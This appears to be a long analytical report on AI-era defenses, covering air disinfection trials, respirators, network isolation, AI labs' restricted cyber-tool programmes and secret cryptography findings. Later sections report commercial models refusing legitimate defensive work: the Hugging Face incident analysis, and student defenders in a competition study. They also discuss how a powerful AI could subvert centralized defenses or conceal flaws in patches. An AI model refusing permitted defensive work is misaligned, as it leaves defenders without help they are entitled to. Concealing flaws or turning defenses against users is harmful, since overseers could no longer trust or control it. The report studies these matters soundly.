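In a stuffy room with one air change an hour, a device that adds four more cuts the virus in the air to a fifth of its original level. A second such device would cut it to a ninth, so the first provides most of the benefit. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends at least five air changes an hour in workplaces. Ventilation alone often cannot provide enough clean air at a reasonable cost in classrooms, gyms and restaurants, according to *A Blueprint for Far-UVC Use in Sustainable Air Disinfection* (2025).

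Conventional germicidal ultraviolet can injure eyes and skin, so installers usually keep it above people's heads or inside a box. Far-UVC has a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates the skin's outer layer, so it can shine into an occupied room. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* describes a 2022 experiment in which far-UVC cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98.4%, the equivalent of 184 air changes an hour. The article's writer works for Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that promotes far-UVC.

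Studies have found far-UVC lamps safe for skin and eyes within regulatory exposure limits, but the lamps can produce ozone, which irritates the lungs and can react with other chemicals to form fine particles. *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter* (Narouei, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied both in a small conference room with little ventilation. Ventilation removes ozone, so the lamps need the closest monitoring in poorly ventilated rooms, which are also where they would help most.

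### Trials in care homes and schools

In trials, cleaning the air has reduced infections much less than the chamber experiment might suggest. *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) tested portable HEPA filters, which trap very fine particles, in English care homes. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) tested conventional ultraviolet light in Australian care homes. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) tested far-UVC in Denmark and counted only infections treated in hospitals. The table shows the change in infections compared with usual care.

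| Trial | Device | Change in infections | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 91 homes | HEPA filters in bedrooms and shared rooms | 8% fewer | 36% fewer to 33% more |
| Australia, 4 homes | Conventional ultraviolet in shared areas | 9% fewer | 23% fewer to 9% more |
| Denmark, 1 treated home | Far-UVC in shared rooms | 88% fewer | 66% to 96% fewer |
| Denmark, 1 treated home | Far-UVC in shared rooms and bedrooms | 31% fewer | 77% fewer to 107% more |

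The Danish result of 88% probably overstates the lamps' effect. The researchers did not assign homes at random, one of them is affiliated with the lamps' maker, and the home with more lamps did worse. The home with the best result also cleaned its shared rooms daily, which most of the others did not. Its total infections, including urinary tract infections, fell by more than its respiratory infections did, which cleaner air can hardly explain.

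The English filters may have been too weak. Each bedroom unit ran on its quietest setting and supplied 60 cubic meters of clean air an hour. In a room of 15 square meters with a 2.5-meter ceiling, that is 1.6 air changes an hour, and reaching five would take about three units. Two air quality scientists interviewed in CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* also estimated one or two air changes an hour. The trial found bedroom filters in use on a median of 97% of days, although the scientists suspected that many units were switched off. Residents may also have caught infections mostly by touch or at close range, where a filter across the room does little.

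Evidence from schools is also mixed. *Air purifiers in classrooms for infection control* (Julin, Elgersma and colleagues, 2026) found that portable purifiers reduced fine particles by 29% in a small Norwegian trial. It also describes an Italian trial in which absences were 12.5% lower with purifiers, a difference that chance could explain. In an American trial, *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools* found no overall reduction in the amount of virus in the air.

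A better test of ultraviolet is under way in 12 French nursing homes, according to *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*. All 848 devices are switched on, but some contain a filter that blocks the ultraviolet, and neither staff nor residents know which devices emit it. The trial covers two winters, the second of which was due to end in April 2026.

The equipment is fairly cheap. Hay and colleagues put the cost of 15 filters at about £10,275 per care home over five years, including electricity and replacement parts. Whether far-UVC costs more than filters depends on the lamp. *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration* objects that a calculation favoring filters assumed a $2,500 lamp when a $500 one was available.

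### Reusable respirators

A respirator is a mask that seals against the face so that the wearer breathes in through a filter. Reusable models have a rubber facepiece and replaceable filters. *The four pillars* proposes stockpiling 40 million respirators for people who run power plants, waterworks and hospitals while everyone else stays at home. At $50 each, they would cost $2 billion.

Under the proposal, masks would ideally have a protection factor of 100, meaning that wearers inhale only 1% of the particles around them. If the masks filtered exhaled air equally well, the amount of virus passing between two wearers would fall 10,000-fold. That is ambitious, since American workplace rules assign reusable half-face respirators a factor of only 10, and many models release exhaled air through an unfiltered valve. But even a factor of 10 in both directions would reduce the amount of virus 100-fold.

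However, people have to take respirators off to eat and sleep. *Reconciling the efficacy and effectiveness of masking on epidemic outcomes* suggests that masks protect populations less than expected partly because infections continue at home, where few people wear them. Respirators are therefore more promising for keeping a power plant staffed than for ending an epidemic.

### Testing Buterin's arithmetic

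In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin suggests, as rough figures, that better air could cut transmission fourfold, that people quarantining as soon as they are infected could cut it threefold, and that simple ways of boosting immunity in the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5). Measles has a reproduction number of about 15, meaning that each case infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold cut would lower that number to about 0.8, and a disease dies out when the number stays below one.

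The fourfold cut from cleaner air is optimistic. If a third of infections happen in homes without clean air, even perfect air everywhere else would cut transmission only threefold. *Blueprint final report* simulates far-UVC lamps in schools, workplaces and leisure venues. With lamps in 80% of that space, cutting transmission by 80% where they were installed, an epidemic still occurred at a reproduction number of 2.5, similar to that of the first Covid strains. The lamps reduced the peak number of infections by up to about 60%.

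Cutting the virus in the air fourfold also may not cut infections fourfold. In a standard model, someone who inhales a dose *d* has a 1 − *e*^(−*d*) chance of infection. At a dose of 0.1, dividing the dose by four cuts the chance of infection by a factor of 3.9. But at a dose of 3, which might occur in a crowded room with a very contagious disease, it cuts the chance only from 95% to 53%.

Buterin's multiplication also assumes that everyone adopts all three measures and that each works as well alongside the others as it does alone. Quarantine undermines the second assumption, because it moves infected people from offices with clean air into homes that may not have it. Intercept Fund's *Ending respiratory infections* puts the realistic ceiling for uptake of a new preventive shot or pill at about 60%. The table shows the reproduction number if that figure applies to all three measures.

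| Coverage | Measles-like disease (15) | Early Covid-like disease (2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| All three measures apply everywhere | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Each measure independently reaches 60% of transmission | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| All three reach the same 60% | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| Clean air and immunity apply everywhere, without fast quarantine | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Clean air and immunity each reach 60%, without fast quarantine | 6.6 | 1.1 |

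If Buterin's factors are right, partial adoption could therefore stop or nearly stop a virus like early Covid. To stop measles, the three measures together would have to cover about 99% of transmission. A virus will also keep spreading among people who adopt none of the measures, even if careful people adopt all three.

The threefold cut from quarantine depends on tests that let people learn within hours that they are infected. Filters and lamps don't need to be updated for a new virus, but someone must detect the virus and develop a test before quarantine can work this well. If an AI does that work during the outbreak, quarantine relies on AI while people are in danger.

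### Blocking routes into a network

Some computer defenses also block a route of attack no matter which flaw the attacker has found. The simplest is network separation. If the computers that control a water plant's pumps have no connection to the office network, an intruder who steals a clerk's password cannot use it to reach the pumps.

Managers still need readings from the plant, which a one-way gateway can provide. The plant's side has a light source and the office's side has only a light detector, so nothing can travel back through the gateway, whatever software the attacker controls. An AI in the office can therefore study every reading but cannot control a pump, and no one has to trust the AI's settings to enforce that limit.

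A computer network kept separate from the internet can still be infected when people carry files or devices into it. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant with an isolated network, probably after someone brought it in on a USB drive. Isolated plants still need software updates, so someone has to check the files and then carry them in.

Stolen passwords are less useful when staff sign in with hardware keys. The key's signature is tied to the address of the website that requests it, so a signature captured by a fake login page won't work on the real site. In 2018, Google said that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring keys in early 2017. A key does not help if malware on the employee's laptop takes over the session after login.

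Offline backups help restore systems after an attack succeeds. In 2017, malware called NotPetya wiped computers across the shipping company Maersk, including nearly all the servers that stored its user accounts and permissions. These servers held copies of one another's data, but Maersk kept them all online. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it, and Maersk used its data to rebuild the network. With a deliberate offline copy, Maersk would not have had to rely on luck. But backups cannot undo the theft of data, and they may contain an intruder's backdoor if the intruder got in before the last backup was made.

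The best argument for manual controls is the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. On December 23, hackers took over the control systems of three power companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also disabled equipment that let the control rooms operate substations remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours, although the control centers were still not fully working more than two months later. Crews could restore power the same way if an AI system opened breakers by mistake.

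Manual operation can be disruptive even when it works. Irish hospitals returned to pen and paper after a ransomware attack in May 2021, but they canceled many appointments, and recovering all the servers took about four months. Staff who have never practiced working by hand would do worse.

### Whether people can build these defenses fast enough

Unlike a patching schedule, these defenses do not become obsolete when attackers get faster. An attacker whose AI designed a new airborne virus every day would still face the same filters, and would do better to spread disease through food, water, insects or touch. Buterin acknowledges that his biological defenses do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules). In computing, an attacker might bypass the defenses by phoning an employee and talking them into making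 a payment.

Attackers can also look for unprotected buildings and networks. A filter raises no alarm when it catches a dangerous virus, so officials still need surveillance to learn that an attack has begun.

For airborne disease and network attacks, the main problem is building defenses quickly enough. Filters, respirators and one-way gateways already exist, and people can install them without AI. Hay and colleagues estimate that filters for every care home in England would cost about £154 million over five years. Cleaning the air properly would take three times as many units and cost roughly £460 million, which a government could afford if better trials showed that it worked. SEJ's *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026) reports that the US government is spending $150 million, about 45 cents per American, to develop new technology for clean indoor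 air. Installing the technology would be an additional cost.

AI could speed up installation without people having to trust it much. In the far-UVC simulation, putting lamps in the riskiest 10% of space prevented 1.8 times as many flu-like infections as placing them at random, and 1.5 times as many Covid-like ones. An AI could suggest the riskiest rooms from floor plans, and people could check its choices with carbon dioxide meters, which show where exhaled air builds up. A bad suggestion would make a lamp less useful but would not stop it from working. An AI could also search for forgotten network connections between a water plant and its office, and engineers could confirm each one by trying to send a message across it.

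Progress without AI would probably be too slow for the technologies in Buterin's plan that do not exist yet, such as tests that detect any infection within hours and treatments that strengthen immunity to many viruses. The plan also depends on a hostile AI not controlling public information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to protect themselves.

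## Defense run by AI laboratories or spread among many defenders

Anyone can buy an air filter, but only a few companies have the AI models best at finding software flaws, and they decide who may use them. Anthropic and OpenAI reserve their strongest security tools for defenders they have vetted. This keeps the tools away from most attackers, but everyone else depends on the two companies' judgment. The alternative is to spread capable models among many defenders, who run them on their own machines. No single company can cut off their access, but attackers can get the same models.

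### Access by invitation

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. In June it extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

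Anthropic restricted the model because it believed no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, so it wanted to give the most important defenders a head start. Anthropic has also given more security teams access to its most powerful models, through several tiers, according to iTnews' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

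OpenAI gave more people access to its cyber tools from the beginning. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a program in which users who pass stricter checks get more powerful tools. Since August, OpenAI's Daybreak program has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally screen requests about hacking, and Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less often.

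OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests for advanced security work, the Daybreak Blue version 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference because the model itself had learned to refuse. But these requests were especially risky. One example asks for a program that gets around a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies. Few hospitals need such a program, so Daybreak Blue may still be useful to them.

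OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and, since September, has required individual users to use hardware security keys. It acknowledges that reduced safeguards add risk from misuse and misalignment. It planned to give only a handful of partners access to the most advanced hacking abilities of its next model, Astra, according to Fortune (2026).

Vetting will protect less as these programs grow. If each approved organization has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its account, a program with 200 organizations has about an 18% chance of at least one such breach a year. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need access. With 200,000 account holders at the same risk, there would be about 200 breaches a year. A stolen account is much less serious than a stolen model if the company notices the misuse quickly,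 because it can then close the account.

### Who can check the results

The arrangements differ in who holds the model, who learns of a flaw, who ships the fix and who can check.

| Arrangement | Who holds the model | Who learns of a flaw first | Who ships the fix | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Glasswing partner scans its own software | Anthropic | The partner | The partner | The partner |
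| Anthropic scans an open-source project | Anthropic | Anthropic and the security firms it hires | The project's maintainers | The maintainers, and anyone once the details are public |
| A defender runs an open-weight model | The defender | The defender | The defender or the software's maker | The defender, and anyone it tells |

When a laboratory leads, the people who receive a flaw report can check that flaw, but outsiders cannot check the program's overall results. After Anthropic's first progress report, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic would not release details and "just says 'trust us'". He found it odd that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, but one of his readers pointed out that he lacked the data to show this.

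Some outside evidence supports Anthropic's position. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic reports this figure and also cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated attacks. Neither result fully answers Schneier's objection, because Mozilla may have searched harder the second time and the simulations measured skill at attack rather than defense.

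Anthropic withholds details of the flaws because attackers could use them before people install the patches. This is a good reason to delay publication, but outsiders could still compare models once the patches are widely installed. They could give public models the old versions of the same programs and count how many of the flaws the models find. They would need models trained before the flaws became public, since the training data of newer models might include them.

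Governments can do some checking in the meantime. OpenAI gave an earlier security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the American and British AI institutes to test its abilities and safeguards. The public then has to trust the institutes, but unlike OpenAI, they do not sell the model.

### Secret findings about encryption

A program usually has one owner who can repair its flaws, but a flaw in the mathematics of encryption affects everyone who relies on that encryption. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses affect "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" but pose no immediate threat to the public. They do not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and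 rely on different mathematics.

The companies reported the findings to the government, restricted access to them, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Every bank, hospital and phone maker that uses the affected encryption has to replace it, and no laboratory can do this for them. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the earliest warning, expect to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027. Even after the encryption is replaced, a spy who recorded messages that used it could read them once an attack becomes practical.

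Secrecy has made it harder for others to prepare. Neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that rumors spread without this information, including fears that major parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that Bitcoin fell sharply while cybersecurity stocks rose sharply.

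Anthropic has published cryptographic attacks that put nobody at immediate risk. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. On November 30, the company published a theoretical attack on some post-quantum encryption. Publication let other cryptographers examine it, and they judged it impractical.

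Nobody outside the companies can do the same for the December findings. Cryptographers could publish a test message encrypted with a shorter key than banks use, and the companies could decrypt it without revealing their method. This would prove they had found something, but it would also reveal which system was weak. It would not prove that longer keys are safe, which is what the public most needs to know.

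The government can see more, but it is not a neutral judge. The US National Security Agency (NSA) both protects American systems and breaks foreign codes. In 2013, the US standards agency NIST advised people to stop using a random number generator it had standardized, after leaked documents suggested the NSA had put a backdoor in it. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

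### Whether to limit the research

The administration asked the laboratories to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all of them did. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports care in disclosing attacks on systems in use but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser, who also worked on the proof about undetectable backdoors, co-founded a company that sells encryption products. According to a passage Willison (2026) posted in July, this is an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world is still moving to new ones.

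Suppose defenders need 18 months to replace the encryption, and a hostile state would find the weakness on its own in 12 months. The table shows how long people would be exposed.

| What the laboratories do | Defenders start | The state can attack | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the weakness and keep the method secret | Now | In 12 months | 6 months |
| Find it, but the state steals the method | Now | In 3 months | 15 months |
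| Do no research | In 12 months or later | In 12 months | 18 months or more |

On these figures, the research helps even if the state steals the method, as long as defenders act on the warning immediately. Without the research, defenders might not start until long after the state did, because a spy who can read messages has a strong reason to keep that secret.

The argument for further research on the same flaw in the old encryption is weaker. The NSA has already told people to switch, so a faster attack would mostly help thieves. Research on the replacements is more valuable because it could reveal weaknesses before defenders spend 18 months switching to them. A pause limited to research on the old systems would therefore be easier to justify than a pause on all codebreaking research.

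### No single system to subvert

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin argues that a powerful AI could take over a centrally run defense and turn it against the people it protects. For example, if a government watches every laboratory and phone for signs of an attack, an AI that controls the surveillance can find everyone who might resist it. A million separate air filters would give it no comparable power. He therefore wants more effort to go into making targets harder to attack, which he calls "armor the sheep", and less into hunting attackers.

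He also points out that a defense need not succeed completely. An AI that already has a powerful position might not attack if there were a high chance that the attack would partly fail. His argument rests on three preconditions:

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and the leading AI does not control them all.
2. The leading AI cannot hack all their defenses at once.
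3. It does not control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Buterin thinks the first could be centralized or decentralized, since governments might all come to depend on one contractor or might choose local and open-source technology. For the second, he expects AI to help developers make critical software secure enough. For the third, he wants people's own devices to run AI that acts in their interests and warns them of manipulation. A Taiwanese app already runs on users' phones and checks messages for scams and rumors. He doubts that everyone will have such tools within a few years, but thinks it might be enough if politicians, officials and key programmers did.

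This also leads him to defend open-weight models. He thinks that defense becomes unrealistic mainly when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, and that open models help others keep up. He does not conclude that people should speed up development of the most advanced AI as long as they publish it, and he calls his arguments speculative.

Kokotajlo agrees with much of this. He favors protecting targets when there is a choice, accepts the warning about hostility to open source, and does not want one dominant AI either. But he thinks that some threats, like murderers, have to be hunted, and that the most powerful AIs at any given time must be aligned, though the world might survive if only weaker ones were misaligned. He also points out that in his scenario nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Running a model on their own computer does not give a person control over the model's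 goals.

He challenged Buterin to write a version of *AI 2027* in which local defenses succeed, and predicted that Buterin would have trouble explaining who builds the protective tools before the leading company's AI starts to undermine them. Davidson was more hopeful, concluding that if physical defenses buy time, one laboratory that solves alignment might be enough even if the others fail. That would be a reason not to merge all the laboratories into a single project.

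Against today's attackers, hunting and hardening work well together. A hospital can isolate its own machines, but it could hardly have found exploit_agent on someone else's server, as Google's researchers did. Hunters who see many networks can warn the hospital without controlling its machines, so an attacker who corrupts the hunters can only send it false warnings.

### How Hugging Face investigated its break-in

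The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest practical case for keeping a capable model in-house. The attacking agents got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. They then collected passwords and other credentials and moved into several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, which helped it notice the intrusion.

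Hugging Face confirms that commercial models then blocked its attempt to analyze the attack, so it ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Fortune (2026), drawing on the company's later report, names Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that refused much of the work. Agents running GLM-5.2 went through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructed the timeline, identified which credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

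Hugging Face did not have to trust GLM-5.2 very much, because an investigator could compare any statement in the agents' account with the log entries they had read. An omission would have been harder to catch, since someone would have had to read the entries the account left out.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack, but says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. OpenAI soon added the company to a trusted access program, giving it a hosted model as well as one it could run itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company's business is sharing open models, so he has an interest in that conclusion.

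### Refusals in a cyber defense competition

Refusals also affect routine defense. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes the AI company Scale's study of 2,390 interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request in the study therefore had a legitimate purpose.

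| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analyzing logs | 0% |
| All requests | 12.2% |

Requests with terms such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. This may explain why Hugging Face had trouble with log analysis and the students did not, since Hugging Face's logs were full of attack commands.

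Models refused students more often when they explained that they had permission. When the researchers rewrote requests to leave out such statements, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. A model has some reason to ignore a claim of permission, because an attacker can make the same claim, but little reason to treat it as a warning sign. Campbell wants systems to confirm permission separately from the request, which is roughly what Daybreak's identity checks do. The study appeared in March 2026, so newer models may refuse more or less often.

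### What openness costs

Defenders who download an open-weight model avoid the vendor's filters, but so do attackers, and nobody can withdraw a model once it is published. Buterin expects wide access to favor defenders eventually, because developers can search their code for flaws before they release it. This is plausible for new software from a well-staffed company, but less reassuring for an old program whose only maintainer already receives more bug reports than they can handle.

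Open models also trail the best closed ones by some months. This lag matters more for finding new flaws than for reading logs. A state with its own advanced model could find flaws that a defender's open model misses, so defenders who rely only on open models are most at risk from the strongest attackers.

Small organizations may not be able to use an open model. A reader of Hugging Face's account asked whether a company without expensive hardware could have done the same analysis. Another reader replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four small AI computers. Even if that is right, a clinic with one technician would still need someone to install the model, test it and read its reports at night.

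Security companies can do this work for the clinic. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that companies such as CrowdStrike, IBM and Cisco may build OpenAI's models into their products. The clinic gets better protection than it could manage alone, but a faulty update from its supplier could hit thousands of customers at once, as a CrowdStrike update did in 2024.

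Copies of a model share the same weaknesses even when they have different owners. An attacker who downloads a copy can practice against it in private, whereas practicing on a hosted model gives the vendor a chance to notice. Using models from many developers might not provide enough independence either. Demski argued that even hundreds of top AI companies would train their models with similar methods and data.

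Local copies are also slower to repair. A vendor can correct a hosted model for every customer in a day. If hospitals run local copies and half of those with the old version update each month, an eighth will still have it after three months. The benefit of this delay is that a bad update would spread just as slowly.

### Central discovery with local approval

Finding a difficult flaw may require the best model available, but confirming it usually does not. A laboratory can therefore search for flaws while the software's owner decides what to change. Anthropic's OSS Scanner works this way for open-source projects that sign up. When Anthropic (2026) announced the free service in October, it acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

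Before approving a laboratory's patch, a maintainer could have an open-weight model from another developer check the flaw and the patch without seeing the laboratory's explanation. A sabotaged patch would then have to get past both the second model and the maintainer.

This arrangement still leaves the laboratory with a list of unreported flaws that could be stolen. By November, Anthropic had yet to report nearly 33,000 possible flaws it had found in open-source software. Many may be minor or false alarms, but the rest would be valuable to a thief. Laboratories could limit this risk by scanning a project only when its maintainers are ready to deal with the results.

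Local approval also cannot reveal a flaw that the laboratory's model missed or concealed. A second laboratory's scan can help maintainers roughly estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one model finds 60 flaws in a program, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second model found half of the first one's flaws, so if the two work independently, it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total near 100. Together they found 80, so about 20 remain. If the models tend to miss the same flaws, the true number is higher, so maintainers should treat 20 as a minimum.

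The same division suits network defense. A central AI service could compare attacks across many hospitals and recommend that one isolate a server, while each hospital keeps its own rules about which machines may go offline. If the central AI failed or turned against its customers, it could mislead every hospital at once, but it could not override those rules.
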